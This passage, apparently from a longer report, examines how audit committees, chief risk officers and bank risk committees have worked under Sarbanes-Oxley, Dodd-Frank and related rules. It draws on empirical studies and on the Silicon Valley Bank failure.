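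Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright found a similar pattern in wider interviews with 30 managers and partners at three of the Big 4, the four largest accounting firms. The magazine CFO, which reported the findings, dates the interviews to 2006. Many interviewees said management still played a key role in hiring and dismissing auditors, and some said chief executives had become more involved since the Act. Wright said committees give weight to management's judgment because it deals with the auditor day to day, and then supply "the formal rubber stamp".

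Like auditors, the directors whom Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed described executives as actively involved in starting and running the process of appointing an auditor. Auditors might exaggerate management's influence, since they spend most of their time with managers, but these directors had a reason to play it down. *What Drives Auditor Selection?* (2014), based on a survey and interviews of audit committee members, also found that management continued to provide input. Dhaliwal and colleagues (2015) also found evidence that executives kept their influence over the choice of auditor after the Act.

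Most of these findings do not distinguish committees that take advice from committees that give up the decision. A committee that asks the finance chief for his opinion and then overrules him is doing what the law intended. Fees are a somewhat better test, because the finance chief and the committee may have different goals for them. Accounting Today's *Audit Committees Found to Have Little Influence on Audit Fees* reports that researchers found finance chiefs often influence or control fee negotiations. Mauldin, one of the researchers, suggested that investors compare how long each side has served. If the finance chief has been at the company for many years and most of the committee is new, he probably dominates. The law gives every committee the same authority, but a committee's influence seems to depend partly on how long its members have served.

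The American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited* summarizes more recent interviews with 21 Big 4 partners, who averaged almost 27 years of experience. The partners considered audit committees more diligent, independent and capable than in earlier periods, and they talked informally with committee chairs more often. But they still thought that the chief executive or finance chief often had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing the auditor.

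### Whether that influence makes auditors lenient

If executives choose the auditor, the auditor may go easy on them. The evidence for this is mixed.

In a study of companies that switched auditors after the Act, the companies were more likely to hire a firm linked to their chief executive or finance chief through a seat on another company's board. The likelihood of misstated accounts then rose more at companies that hired a linked auditor than at those that did not. Their profits were also more likely to just meet or beat a benchmark, which can be a sign that someone adjusted the figures. Executives who already meant to distort the accounts may have looked for a friendly auditor, but in that case their influence over the choice would still have done harm.

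*Auditor Hiring Control* (2023) varied who controlled the hiring of auditors in separate experiments with experienced auditors and with people who prepare company accounts. Both groups saw management as more powerful when it controlled the choice. Less expectedly, auditors who saw management as more powerful were also more willing to challenge it, perhaps because they became more alert to pressure. This result weakens the simple view that auditors defer to managers who control their hiring, but it doesn't establish another explanation, because an experiment cannot reproduce the prospect of losing a client worth millions of dollars a year.

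People who choose auditors do seem to value accuracy. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence*, tested which qualities sophisticated and experienced participants wanted in an auditor. A record of accurate opinions explained more of their choices than the partner's experience, the firm's regulatory record or its quality controls. How well the auditor communicated with management and the committee mattered about as much as accuracy. Good communication can mean explaining a problem clearly or being easy to get along with. The bidders in Fiolleau and colleagues' case were offering some of that second quality.

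### Disputes that never reach the committee

The audit committee is legally required to resolve the software company's dispute over $30 million of revenue, but it will probably never hear about it. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright found that auditors and management often tried to settle such issues before the committee learned of them, and that in many cases the committee played a passive role. CFO magazine reported that about half of the auditors said discussions with the committee did not help resolve disputes with management. The partners in the American Accounting Association's later summary likewise said that executives and auditors typically resolved contentious issues between themselves first.

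Rule 10A-3 does not require an auditor to bring every disagreement to the audit committee, and a committee that heard them all would have little time for other work. Wright told the magazine that many committees preferred to oversee disputes rather than mediate them. A committee that oversees a dispute learns that the two sides have agreed on, say, $18 million, while one that mediates would also hear why the auditor had started at $10 million and could ask whether the compromise had any basis in the accounting rules.

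The directors interviewed by Cohen, Hayes and colleagues disagreed about what their role in accounting disputes should be, which the researchers attributed to different interpretations of the law. Although the clause is unusually direct, it left the directors unsure when they are responsible for resolving a dispute.

The audit committee may influence a dispute even when the auditor and the finance chief settle it privately. The finance chief may give way because he expects the directors to side with the auditor and doesn't want to lose in front of them. Interviews about committee meetings would miss this influence. It may be one reason that the same auditors who called committees passive in disputes also called them more powerful than before.

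Audit committees sometimes push for less disclosure. US auditors must now describe "critical audit matters" in their reports, meaning the parts of the audit that required especially difficult judgment. The partners in the American Accounting Association's summary said that this requirement had led to more discussion with committees, and sometimes to tension, because committees pressed them to limit the wording to protect sensitive information. Directors who are independent of management may still share its wish to avoid bad publicity.

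### Better committees, and perhaps better accounts

The Act changed how committees behave. Auditors had described them as playing a "passive, ritualistic role" before 2002, when auditors and committees met two or three times a year. By 2006 they met more than six times a year on average, and auditors found committee members more knowledgeable and quicker to ask hard questions. The Act also created an audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A 2005 PCAOB speech, *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Post-Enron Environment*, identified the relationship among companies, auditors and audit committees as the source of the most concrete changes.

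*The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (Beasley and colleagues, 2009) gives the most balanced picture of the committees' own work. It draws on interviews with 42 members of US audit committees about six areas of that work. Many members tried hard to monitor financial reporting and wanted to avoid sitting on a ceremonial committee, but the researchers found both real monitoring and ceremony in all six areas. Answers differed notably between members with and without accounting expertise, and between those who had joined before and after the Act. Because the directors were describing their own diligence, their admissions of ceremony are more persuasive than their claims of hard work.

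It is harder to show that the committees made the accounts more reliable. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers on the Act. Surveys of informed people suggested that the Act had improved financial reporting. Its direct costs were substantial and fell most heavily on smaller companies, but they declined over time. *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (The D&O Diary, 2014) summarized the review as finding that many of the dire consequences critics had predicted did not occur, but that it was also difficult to make the case that the Act as a whole had been beneficial.

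The effect of audit committees is hard to isolate because Congress changed many things at once. If fraud fell after 2002, the cause might be the committees, the executives' signatures, the checks on controls, the new regulator or the memory of Enron. *The effect of governance reforms on financial reporting fraud* gets around part of this problem by comparing companies that the reforms forced to change with companies that already complied. Forcing companies to have more independent directors on the whole board significantly reduced the rate of fraud. Requiring a fully independent audit committee had a weaker effect, and banning auditors from selling most other services had no effect.

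More recently, Doxey and colleagues put audit quality at a historic high, based on how rarely companies have to correct accounts they have already published. This measure misses errors that nobody finds, and it doesn't show which of the Act's reforms led to the improvement.

### Risks the Act left with management

The audit committee's legal powers concern the accounts and the auditor. If a bank lends too much to builders but reports every loan correctly, section 301 does not give its audit committee the power to stop the lending, even if the committee's members are independent, the auditor is strict and the financial controls are excellent.

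The New York Stock Exchange's rules come closest to covering such a risk. They require the audit committee to discuss the company's policies on assessing and managing risk. But the exchange's commentary assigns that work to the chief executive and senior management, and it allows companies, particularly financial ones, to handle risk through some other body. The committee then has to review that body's processes only in a general way. The duty to discuss the policies does not include the power to change them, and the rules do not specify whose view prevails if the directors think the company is taking too much risk.

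In a 2009 survey summarized by the NC State ERM Initiative, a university center on risk management, audit committee members rated their oversight least effective on information technology, fraud, the financial crisis and the significant risks facing their companies, and said the information they received on these subjects was poor. More recently, the audit partners in the American Accounting Association's summary found that committees often lacked expertise in computer security and relied on their auditors to educate them.

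A busy audit committee can still give these risks little attention. *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* (2021) surveyed members about one part of their job, overseeing the controls covered by section 404. Even within that part, they spent the least time on information and communication and on controls over revenue, the item in dispute at the software company. Someone else had to watch the risks outside the accounts, and some writers say that banks appointed chief risk officers partly in response to the Act, although it does not mention the post.

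## Chief risk officers before the law defined them, 1990s to 2008

A chief risk officer is the executive who measures and manages risk across a whole bank, from unpaid loans to trading losses. James Lam held the post at companies such as GE Capital Market Services as early as the 1990s, according to Banking Dive. Among the large listed US banks studied in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), 40 percent had a chief risk officer or an equivalent in 1994, and all of them did by 2008.

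No US statute defined a chief risk officer's powers until after the financial crisis. Each bank decided whether the officer could refuse a trade, whom the officer reported to, and how much the job paid.

Banks were nevertheless under pressure to appoint chief risk officers. In 1996 international bank regulators required banks to measure the losses they could suffer from changes in market prices and to hold capital against them. The regulators later extended this requirement to operational risk, such as fraud and computer failure. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and other new rules followed the scandals of the early 2000s. Kim Pernell, a sociologist at the University of Toronto, told the university's news service that chief executives promoted their risk experts to show that they were complying and taking risk seriously.

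### Offices as evidence of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman had already explained, in her work on employment law, why firms respond to vague laws by creating posts. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarizes Edelman's 1992 article, explains that employers therefore had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance. She thought firms had the most room to do this when a law was ambiguous, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced.

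An employer in that position would struggle to prove that none of its managers discriminates. But it can easily write a policy and open an equal opportunity office with someone in charge, all of which a judge or inspector can see. Edelman called such arrangements symbolic structures. They can still be useful, since the person in charge may take the job seriously and change how the firm hires. The abstract of a research grant to Edelman, on Grantome, leaves open whether these structures lead employees to assert their legal rights.

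The officer also has to decide what the law requires in particular cases. Suppose an employee complains that her supervisor denied her a promotion because she is a woman. The equal opportunity officer may treat this as a clash of personalities and move her to another team, which ends the quarrel without deciding whether the supervisor discriminated. If enough firms handle complaints this way, it becomes the normal way to comply. Edelman (2016) argued in *Working Law* that courts had come to defer to such arrangements, so firms had helped to define the law that was supposed to control them.

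A bank facing a general demand to control its risks could point to its chief risk officer. The officer could then partly decide what "controlling risk" meant, and did not have to take it to mean reducing risk. A drug maker's quality unit has less freedom to interpret its job because the FDA listed what the unit must approve or reject.

### More risk officers, more new derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) examined what banks did after appointing chief risk officers by looking at the derivatives that the 157 largest US banks held between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a currency, an interest rate or a company's debt.

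The researchers separated traditional derivatives from newer ones. Futures and forwards, which fix a price today for a later sale, have traded in US markets for centuries. The newer ones were swaps, credit derivatives and options that two parties negotiate privately. These expose a bank to the risk that the other party will not pay, or that the bank cannot get out of the contract at a reasonable price.

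Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the newer derivatives, but no more likely to use the traditional ones. If these banks had just been expanding their derivatives business overall, both kinds should have grown. Holdings of credit derivatives rose sharply at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo after they appointed chief risk officers, but the whole market was also growing fast, so individual examples are weak evidence.

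Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is about what risk experts wanted. Banks had hired them in the turbulent 1980s to help manage crises, but they lost influence in the 1990s, when the economy boomed and catastrophe seemed remote. They regained it by presenting themselves as people who could raise profits. Their new aim was to maximize risk-adjusted returns, the profit a bank earns for each unit of risk it takes.

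Suppose a bank's property loans earn $8 million a year for every $100 million of capital the bank holds against possible losses. According to the bank's model, its credit derivatives earn $15 million for the same amount of capital. An officer who wants the highest risk-adjusted return will move capital from the loans to the derivatives. But if the model understates the risk and the derivatives need $300 million of capital instead of $100 million, they earn only $5 million per $100 million, less than the loans. This mistake is more likely with a new product, because there are few past losses to base the model on.

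The same aim changes how an officer sees unused room under a risk limit. If the board allows possible losses of $500 million and the bank is at $350 million, a cautious officer will welcome the $150 million margin, while one who wants to maximize returns will see it as capacity that earns nothing for shareholders. The American Sociological Association's account of the study describes risk officers who wanted to shrink these safety margins and used derivatives to bring risk close to the permitted limit.

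In *The Rise of Risky Derivatives*, an earlier paper on the same subject, Dobbin (2016) argued that risk experts sold compliance as a way to increase shareholder value and did not overstate what the law required. This differs from what sociologists had come to expect of compliance staff, who often make their own jobs more important by exaggerating the danger of punishment.

The second explanation concerns everyone else in the bank. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for people's tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. Dobbin and his co-authors suggest that organizations do something similar, and that once a bank had a chief risk officer, its trading desk managers assumed someone else was handling risk and policed themselves less. In terms of the three lines model, the managers who owned the risk stopped acting as owners because the bank had appointed someone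 to monitor them.

In a talk summarized in UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate*, Dobbin said that chief executives who owned a lot of their bank's shares and institutional investors with large holdings could restrain risk officers. Both groups would lose heavily if the bank's bets went wrong.

The study does not establish that the appointments caused the growth in derivatives. Banks chose when to create the post, and a bank that planned to expand into credit derivatives had an obvious reason to hire someone who understood them. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk departments. The figures also don't show why a bank bought derivatives. They would look much the same if the risk officer had pressed for them, if the traders had become less cautious, or if the chief executive had wanted the business all along and appointed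 a risk officer to reassure regulators.

Pernell also noted that many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. She wondered whether Canadian officers had a different idea of their job, or whether chief executives and investors there controlled them better.

### Measuring an officer's standing

Ellul and Yerramilli asked whether the strength of a bank's risk department mattered. They suspected that some banks appointed risk managers "without giving them any real powers, merely to satisfy bank supervisors". If that was generally true, a department that was stronger on paper should make no difference to a bank's losses.

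They studied 72 listed banks that held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From the banks' annual filings for 1994 to 2009, they collected six facts by hand:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay;
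- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance;
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

They combined these into an index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights each item by how the items vary together. They therefore did not have to decide for themselves whether an officer's pay matters more than how active the committee is.

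The index is imprecise because banks must disclose the pay of only their five highest-paid executives. When the chief risk officer was not one of them, the researchers assumed pay slightly below the fifth executive's. Pay and rank are also indirect signs of power, since a bank may pay a risk officer well for rarely objecting.

The researchers then measured each bank's tail risk, its exposure to rare but severe losses, by calculating how far its shares fell on the worst 5 percent of trading days each year. The average fall was 4.7 percent.

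Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between banks, had about 11 percent less tail risk. From 1995 to 2010, the same gap was associated with 5 to 13 percent less tail risk, depending on the method. That means its shares would have fallen by 4.1 to 4.4 percent on an average bad day, instead of 4.7 percent.

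That difference is modest and depends partly on how the researchers built the index. The 13 percent figure comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference between cautious and aggressive banks. *Internet Appendix for "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk"* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) repeats this comparison with two other versions of the index. Both gave smaller estimates, and neither was statistically significant. The results for the crisis years held up with both versions.

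Cautious banks may also choose both strong risk departments and safer business. If so, the department may not be what keeps them safe. This is plausible because the banks with the highest tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had weaker risk departments than other banks over the following decade and did not strengthen them any faster. A bank's attitude to risk seems to last even after it has lost money.

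Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the effect of a strong risk department from the effect of a bank's appetite for risk. They used the changes that other banks of similar size had made between 1998 and 2000 to predict how strong a bank's department would be later, and still found lower risk at banks with stronger departments. This method works only if those changes had no other connection with the bank's later risk. The researchers conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result, and that the two causes are very difficult to tell apart.

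They also added ten prominent investment banks, including Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch, and the main results held. Merrill had no chief risk officer before its mortgage losses, according to press coverage cited in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011). *Reporting for duty*, a trade magazine article, reports that Merrill later hired two people to share the job.

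### A title with or without power

Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much standing that officer and the board's risk committee had. Many banks had a chief risk officer who lacked that standing. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, which count each bank once a year, a chief risk officer was present 81 percent of the time, but was an executive only 40 percent of the time and among the five highest-paid people only 21 percent of the time. In 69 percent of cases, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

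The recruiter Neil Hindle said in Treasury & Risk's *Bank Risk Officers Earn Big Bucks* (2011) that five years earlier a chief risk officer typically reported no higher than the chief financial officer. He said the job paid up to $10 million at large institutions, compared with $500,000 in 2001.

A chief risk officer with little authority could produce the licensing effect that Pernell and colleagues describe. Traders become less careful because the bank has a risk officer, but the officer lacks the rank to stop them. An officer with more authority may have the same effect on traders but can also refuse their proposals. Both findings can therefore be true of the same group of banks, with more risky derivatives where the post existed and smaller losses where the officer had authority.

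The two studies also measured different outcomes. A bank can hold many derivatives and still have low tail risk if it uses them to offset other risks or keeps its positions balanced. An early version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, from 2010, reported that banks with strong risk departments traded derivatives less actively. The difference was no longer significant in the later version, which accounted for the disproportionately large trading operations of the very largest banks. The evidence in favor of strong risk departments is therefore about losses, and there is little sign that they kept banks out of derivatives.

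Pernell thinks that promoting risk experts made matters worse because it gave power to people who wanted to maximize returns. If so, a powerful risk officer should be more dangerous than a weak one, but Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest the opposite. The board may explain some of this disagreement. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's risk committee, the committee's quality accounted for most of the link with fewer bad loans and lower tail risk in the crisis. An officer who wants to take as much risk as the limit allows may do less harm if the directors who set the limit understand banking and meet often. But neither study measured what individual officers were trying to achieve.

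### Risk officers who drew their own boundaries

Anette Mikes, then at Harvard Business School, interviewed the officers. She conducted 75 interviews at two large banks between 2001 and 2005, and 53 more at five others between 2006 and 2010. She gave all the banks false names. She studied "boundary-work", a sociologist's term for the arguments experts use to establish which tasks belong to them and which do not.

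Risk officers at "Fraser Bank" expanded their job through measurement. In the early 1990s, the treasurer managed the risk of losses from changes in market prices, and the head of credit made the big lending decisions. The risk department introduced statistical models and described the older methods as less professional. It then took over most financial risks from the treasurer. The head of credit joined the department and spent more time managing the loan portfolio as a whole. The risk officers judged their progress by how much of the bank's risk their models covered, and they went on to measure risks the bank had considered unmeasurable, such as tax and computer problems.

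These measurements eventually affected pay. The department estimated each division's "economic capital", roughly the largest loss the division was likely to suffer in a year. Fraser used the figure to judge how profitable the division was and based bonuses mainly on growth in that profit, so a higher estimate of risk could reduce the bonuses of a division's staff.

In the mid-1990s, the bank's economic capital team came to believe that some divisions were taking more risk than their past losses showed, and it proposed a new formula. The bank's fastest-growing and most profitable division objected that the new charge was unacceptably high. During the two-year dispute, the division's experts attacked the formula because no other bank used it, and accused the team's head of a personal vendetta. He had presented the method at industry conferences as leading-edge work. He and his team eventually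 left the bank.

Fraser then appointed a director to oversee all risk measurement. He chose a physicist from the division that had won the dispute to run the economic capital team, and gave the most powerful divisions seats on the group that guided its work. In November 2002 everyone approved a formula close to the industry average, which raised the capital charged to every division, though not drastically. The risk department kept the right to set the numbers, even though it had lost the argument about how much risk the division with the largest profits was taking.

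At "Goethebank", which appointed a chief risk officer after losing money in the 1998 Russian crisis, the risk staff trusted numbers less. They measured only what they thought could be measured, and kept figures out of areas they believed called for judgment. For the bank's larger uncertainties, they gave senior managers descriptions of possible futures and their own expert opinions. They avoided separating themselves sharply from the business staff because they wanted to influence decisions before they were made. Mikes thought Fraser's approach was better at creating an independent department, but that such departments had little to contribute on strategic dangers that nobody could measure. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, she called the role at Fraser "strategic controller" and the one at Goethebank "strategic advisor".

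The chief risk officer of "Bank A", a British lender, kept his job narrow. He reported to the finance director and wanted automated rules to make as many lending decisions as possible. He covered only loans similar enough to have a reliable history, such as British mortgages. Each month he told the board how expected losses had changed and why, for example because the bank's mix of loans had changed. His estimates were reliable only as long as the pattern of losses stayed the same. He did not consider it his job to discuss with the board what might happen if conditions changed drastically, and left that to the chief executive and the directors.

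## Bank risk committees and chief risk officers under the Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 to today

In July 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required larger listed banks to have a risk committee of the board. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the holding companies that own banks, also required the largest of those companies to appoint a chief risk officer. The rules specify whom the officer reports to and what the committee must review, but they do not give the officer the power to veto a loan or a trade.

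### A committee in the statute, an officer in the rule

Section 165(h) of the Act required the Federal Reserve to make every publicly traded bank holding company with at least $10 billion in assets set up a risk committee. Each committee had to oversee risk management across its company and include at least one expert who had managed risk at a large, complex firm. Congress let the Federal Reserve decide how many members had to be independent.

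The Federal Reserve required these companies to have a chief risk officer, a position section 165 does not mention. It relied on another part of the section, which ordered stricter standards for holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve proposed the requirement in December 2011, adopted it in March 2014 as part of its Regulation YY, and gave companies until January 1, 2015, to comply.

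In May 2018 Congress eased the rules for midsize banks, raising the threshold for a risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion in assets. The threshold for a chief risk officer stayed at $50 billion. The Federal Reserve rewrote Regulation YY the following year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), holding companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets now need both a committee and an officer, and a very similar rule covers larger ones.

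Under eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (current as of July 10, 2026), the risk committee of a company with at least $100 billion in assets must approve and periodically review the company's risk management policies and oversee how the company carries them out. This must be the committee's only job, so a bank can't give the work to its audit committee. The risk committee must also report directly to the board, meet at least quarterly, and keep full records, including records of its decisions on risk.

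The independence requirement for risk committees is weaker than the one for audit committees. The chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the company in the past three years and is not a close relative of a recent executive. The rule sets no such test for the other members, so it does not bar the chief executive from sitting on the committee.

The chief risk officer must also have experience with the risks of large, complex financial firms. She oversees the setting of risk limits for the whole company, monitors whether business units keep to them, and tests the company's controls. She reports directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Her pay must be consistent with assessing the bank's risks objectively, which would be hard to reconcile with a bonus based mainly on trading profits. But the rule does not specify who hires her, sets her pay or can dismiss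 her.

The chief risk officer must also report weaknesses in risk management to the risk committee and resolve them "in a timely manner". This makes her answerable for results she may be unable to produce. If traders keep exceeding their limits, for example, she needs the chief executive or the board to make them stop.

### Who approves a risky product

Suppose a bank with $150 billion in assets wants to offer companies a deposit account that pays high interest and lets them withdraw everything on a day's notice. The head of corporate banking expects the account to bring in $10 billion, which the bank would invest in ten-year bonds. The chief risk officer objects that many of these customers are in the same industry and would probably withdraw their money at the same time.

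Regulation YY has detailed rules on liquidity, meaning the bank's ability to pay its debts when they are due. At least once a year, the board must decide how much liquidity risk the bank may take. Senior management sets specific limits within that amount. It must also approve any new product before the bank offers it, and consider whether the bank would stay within the board's limit under both current and stressed conditions.

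The chief risk officer may be one of the senior managers who discuss the account, but the rule does not require her consent. If they approve it over her objection, she can take the matter to the risk committee. The directors can then use their general authority over the company to stop the product, but the regulation does not require them to. Her objection does not make the account illegal to sell, unlike a quality unit's rejection of a batch of medicine.

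The managers also have some control over the evidence used to judge whether the account fits within the board's limit. That judgment depends on how much money customers would withdraw in a crisis, and the regulation makes senior management responsible for approving the assumptions in the bank's liquidity stress tests. A review function independent of the staff who raise the bank's funds must evaluate those assumptions at least once a year and report serious problems in writing to the board or the risk committee, but the bank may already have sold the accounts and bought the bonds by then.

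### Standards that separate ownership from monitoring

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve supervises their holding companies. In 2014 the OCC issued guidelines, known as the heightened standards, for national banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The OCC said the guidelines would further Dodd-Frank's goal of a stronger financial system by focusing managers and directors on risk management.

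The guidelines put the three lines model into bank supervision almost unchanged. Front-line units, such as lending and trading departments, must manage "all of the risks associated with their activities", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Simpson Thacher discusses OCC Guidelines for Bank Risk Guidance* (2014). They report on their risk limits to the risk department at least quarterly. The risk department must assess the bank's risks independently of the front line and the chief executive.

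*OCC Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards for Certain Large Insured National Banks* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) protects the head of risk more than Regulation YY does. Under the guidelines, the board or its risk committee should approve the head of risk's appointment, removal and pay. The head of risk should have unrestricted access to the board, and no front-line executive should oversee the risk department.

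The guidelines also say that the risk department should tell the chief executive and the board or risk committee when its assessment differs significantly from a front-line unit's. If its assessment differs significantly from the chief executive's, it should tell the board or the committee. Directors should be prepared to question management's decisions and, when necessary, oppose those that would exceed the bank's risk appetite or endanger the bank.

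The guidelines require significant disputes to be reported to the directors but don't settle who should win them. If the analyst and the head of lending disagree about the rent forecast for a $40 million office block, the risk department must first decide whether the dispute is significant enough to report. Even if it is, the guidelines don't require the head of lending to wait for the directors before making the loan.

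The standards are also guidelines, which gives the OCC more discretion over enforcement. When a bank falls short, the agency can choose whether to demand a plan to correct the problem. If it demands a plan and the bank does not carry it out, the agency can issue an order.

### Banks that had to change

Dodd-Frank forced some banks to create a risk committee or appoint a chief risk officer, while others already had them. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper) used this difference to test whether the requirements made banks safer, with data on 94 listed banks from 2005 to 2015.

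The committee rule applied to 52 of these banks both when the Act passed and when the Federal Reserve measured their size in 2014. In 2010, 38 of them already had a risk committee and 14 did not. The researchers compared how risk changed in the two groups, leaving out the years between the Act and each bank's compliance. Other parts of Dodd-Frank, such as its stress tests, should have affected both groups similarly, so a larger fall in risk among the 14 banks would suggest that the new committees had helped. The researchers also compared 19 banks that already had a chief risk officer with only four that did not.

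The study's main measure of risk was the volatility of a bank's daily share returns. After the crisis, volatility fell from 2.9 to 1.6 percent at banks that already had a risk committee, and from 2.6 to 1.7 percent at those that had to create one. It fell slightly less at the banks that had to create a committee, but the difference was not statistically significant.

After the researchers adjusted for differences such as size and profits, the four banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer unexpectedly ended up with more volatile shares than the comparison implied. The gap was 0.4 percentage points, or 23 percent of the median bank's volatility. Tail risk also rose relative to the comparison group.

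That seems to support Pernell and colleagues' finding that risk officers encouraged riskier business. But the effect on volatility disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Volatility had risen more during the crisis at banks that already had a risk officer, so it had further to fall afterward. Four banks are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

The researchers also compared banks just above and just below $10 billion in assets, which should be similar except that the law requires only the larger ones to have a committee. Using data on banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion, they found no significant difference in risk at the threshold. They could not do the same for chief risk officers because only three suitable banks were close enough to $50 billion.

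The committees did appear to help on one measure. Moody's, a credit rating firm, estimates the chance that a company will default within a year. This estimate averaged 0.6 percent across all the banks. It fell by about 0.2 percentage points more at banks that had to create a committee meeting the main legal requirements than in the comparison group. Balasubramanyan and colleagues write that the effect disappears without the crisis years, but their results still show a significant fall at banks that created any kind of risk committee. The second method showed no such effect.

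They conclude that requiring a committee or an officer did little to reduce risk. But with so few banks, their estimates can't rule out that a new committee cut tail risk by about a tenth, roughly the difference that Ellul and Yerramilli found between banks with stronger and weaker risk departments. The data also end in 2015, the year of the deadlines, so for banks that waited to comply, they include little or no evidence about what happened afterward.

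The study also could not measure how much authority an officer had. It counted any executive with "risk" in the job title because public filings did not show whether that person reported to both the chief executive and the committee or had the required expertise. Banks may have created the posts without giving them any power. Alternatively, closer attention to risk may have led some banks to take less risk and others to take more.

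Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues developed the second explanation in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021). They found that creating a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average, but they argue that a committee can be valuable even so. On this view, a committee that works well keeps the bank at the level of risk it has chosen, which may be high. Legislators who want banks to take less risk than their shareholders would like therefore need another rule, such as a higher capital requirement.

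Two studies of the years before Dodd-Frank, both discussed by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, suggest that how a firm organizes risk oversight matters. Hines and Peters (2015) found that the risk committees that financial firms formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 had a largely symbolic effect. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. The result for chief risk officers gives some support to Regulation YY's direct reporting line from the officer to directors.

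### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies and their investors, failed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. Its holding company had grown from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021 as customers deposited money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly once they doubted the bank.

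The bank had no working chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left the company in October. Her replacement, Kim Olson, started in December, according to investingLive's *SVB did not have a chief risk officer* (2023), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Between April and December, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from below 0.5 percent to above 4 percent. Regulation YY requires a bank to appoint a chief risk officer but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves.

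The vacancy cannot explain the whole failure, because the bank had exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk at various times since 2017, including when it had a risk officer. The board's risk committee also met 18 times in 2022, according to the bank's proxy statement, though the rule requires only four meetings a year. Such frequent meetings would have raised the bank's score on Ellul and Yerramilli's index.

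In its April review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed senior managers for failing to manage basic interest rate and liquidity risk, and the directors for failing to hold them accountable. Management had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and even a committee that meets every three weeks can still miss a danger if the people who created it also prepare the reports.

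The bank also changed how it measured interest-rate risk. Its model compared how rising rates would affect the value of its bonds and its deposits. Suppose the bonds last six years on average and staff assume that customers keep their deposits for two. The model will estimate a large loss if rates rise, because of the four-year mismatch. If staff instead assume that customers keep their deposits for four years, the mismatch falls to two years and the estimated loss shrinks, even though the bank holds the same bonds and customers can still withdraw their money the next day.

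Silicon Valley Bank changed its model's assumptions in April 2022, the month its chief risk officer stopped doing the job. It assumed, with little evidence, that deposits would stay longer, which made its interest rate risk appear smaller. It also removed contracts that would have protected it against rising rates. When it failed its own liquidity stress tests, it again changed some of the assumptions. The revised interest rate model made the bank's risk appear acceptable under its limits without anyone having to overrule a risk officer, much as Barr Laboratories had retested failing drug batches until they passed.

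Federal Reserve examiners had noticed many of these problems. Until 2021 they rated the bank's management as satisfactory, even though they had repeatedly found weaknesses in how it managed risk. In May 2022 they told the company that its board oversight, risk management and internal audit were all ineffective, and that summer they lowered its ratings. In November they formally criticized its interest rate model. When the bank failed, they were still working on an agreement that would commit it to fixing its risk management, and it had 31 supervisory warnings outstanding, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they found.

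The review also blamed the 2018 law and how the Federal Reserve carried it out, which reduced the requirements for banks of this size and encouraged less assertive supervision. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, published by American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, instead emphasized inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases. But the 2018 changes mostly eased capital, liquidity and stress test requirements, and Silicon Valley Bank still had to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. Its failure is therefore evidence that those two requirements could not protect a bank whose managers controlled the information its directors received.

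### Narrowing the rules in 2025 and 2026

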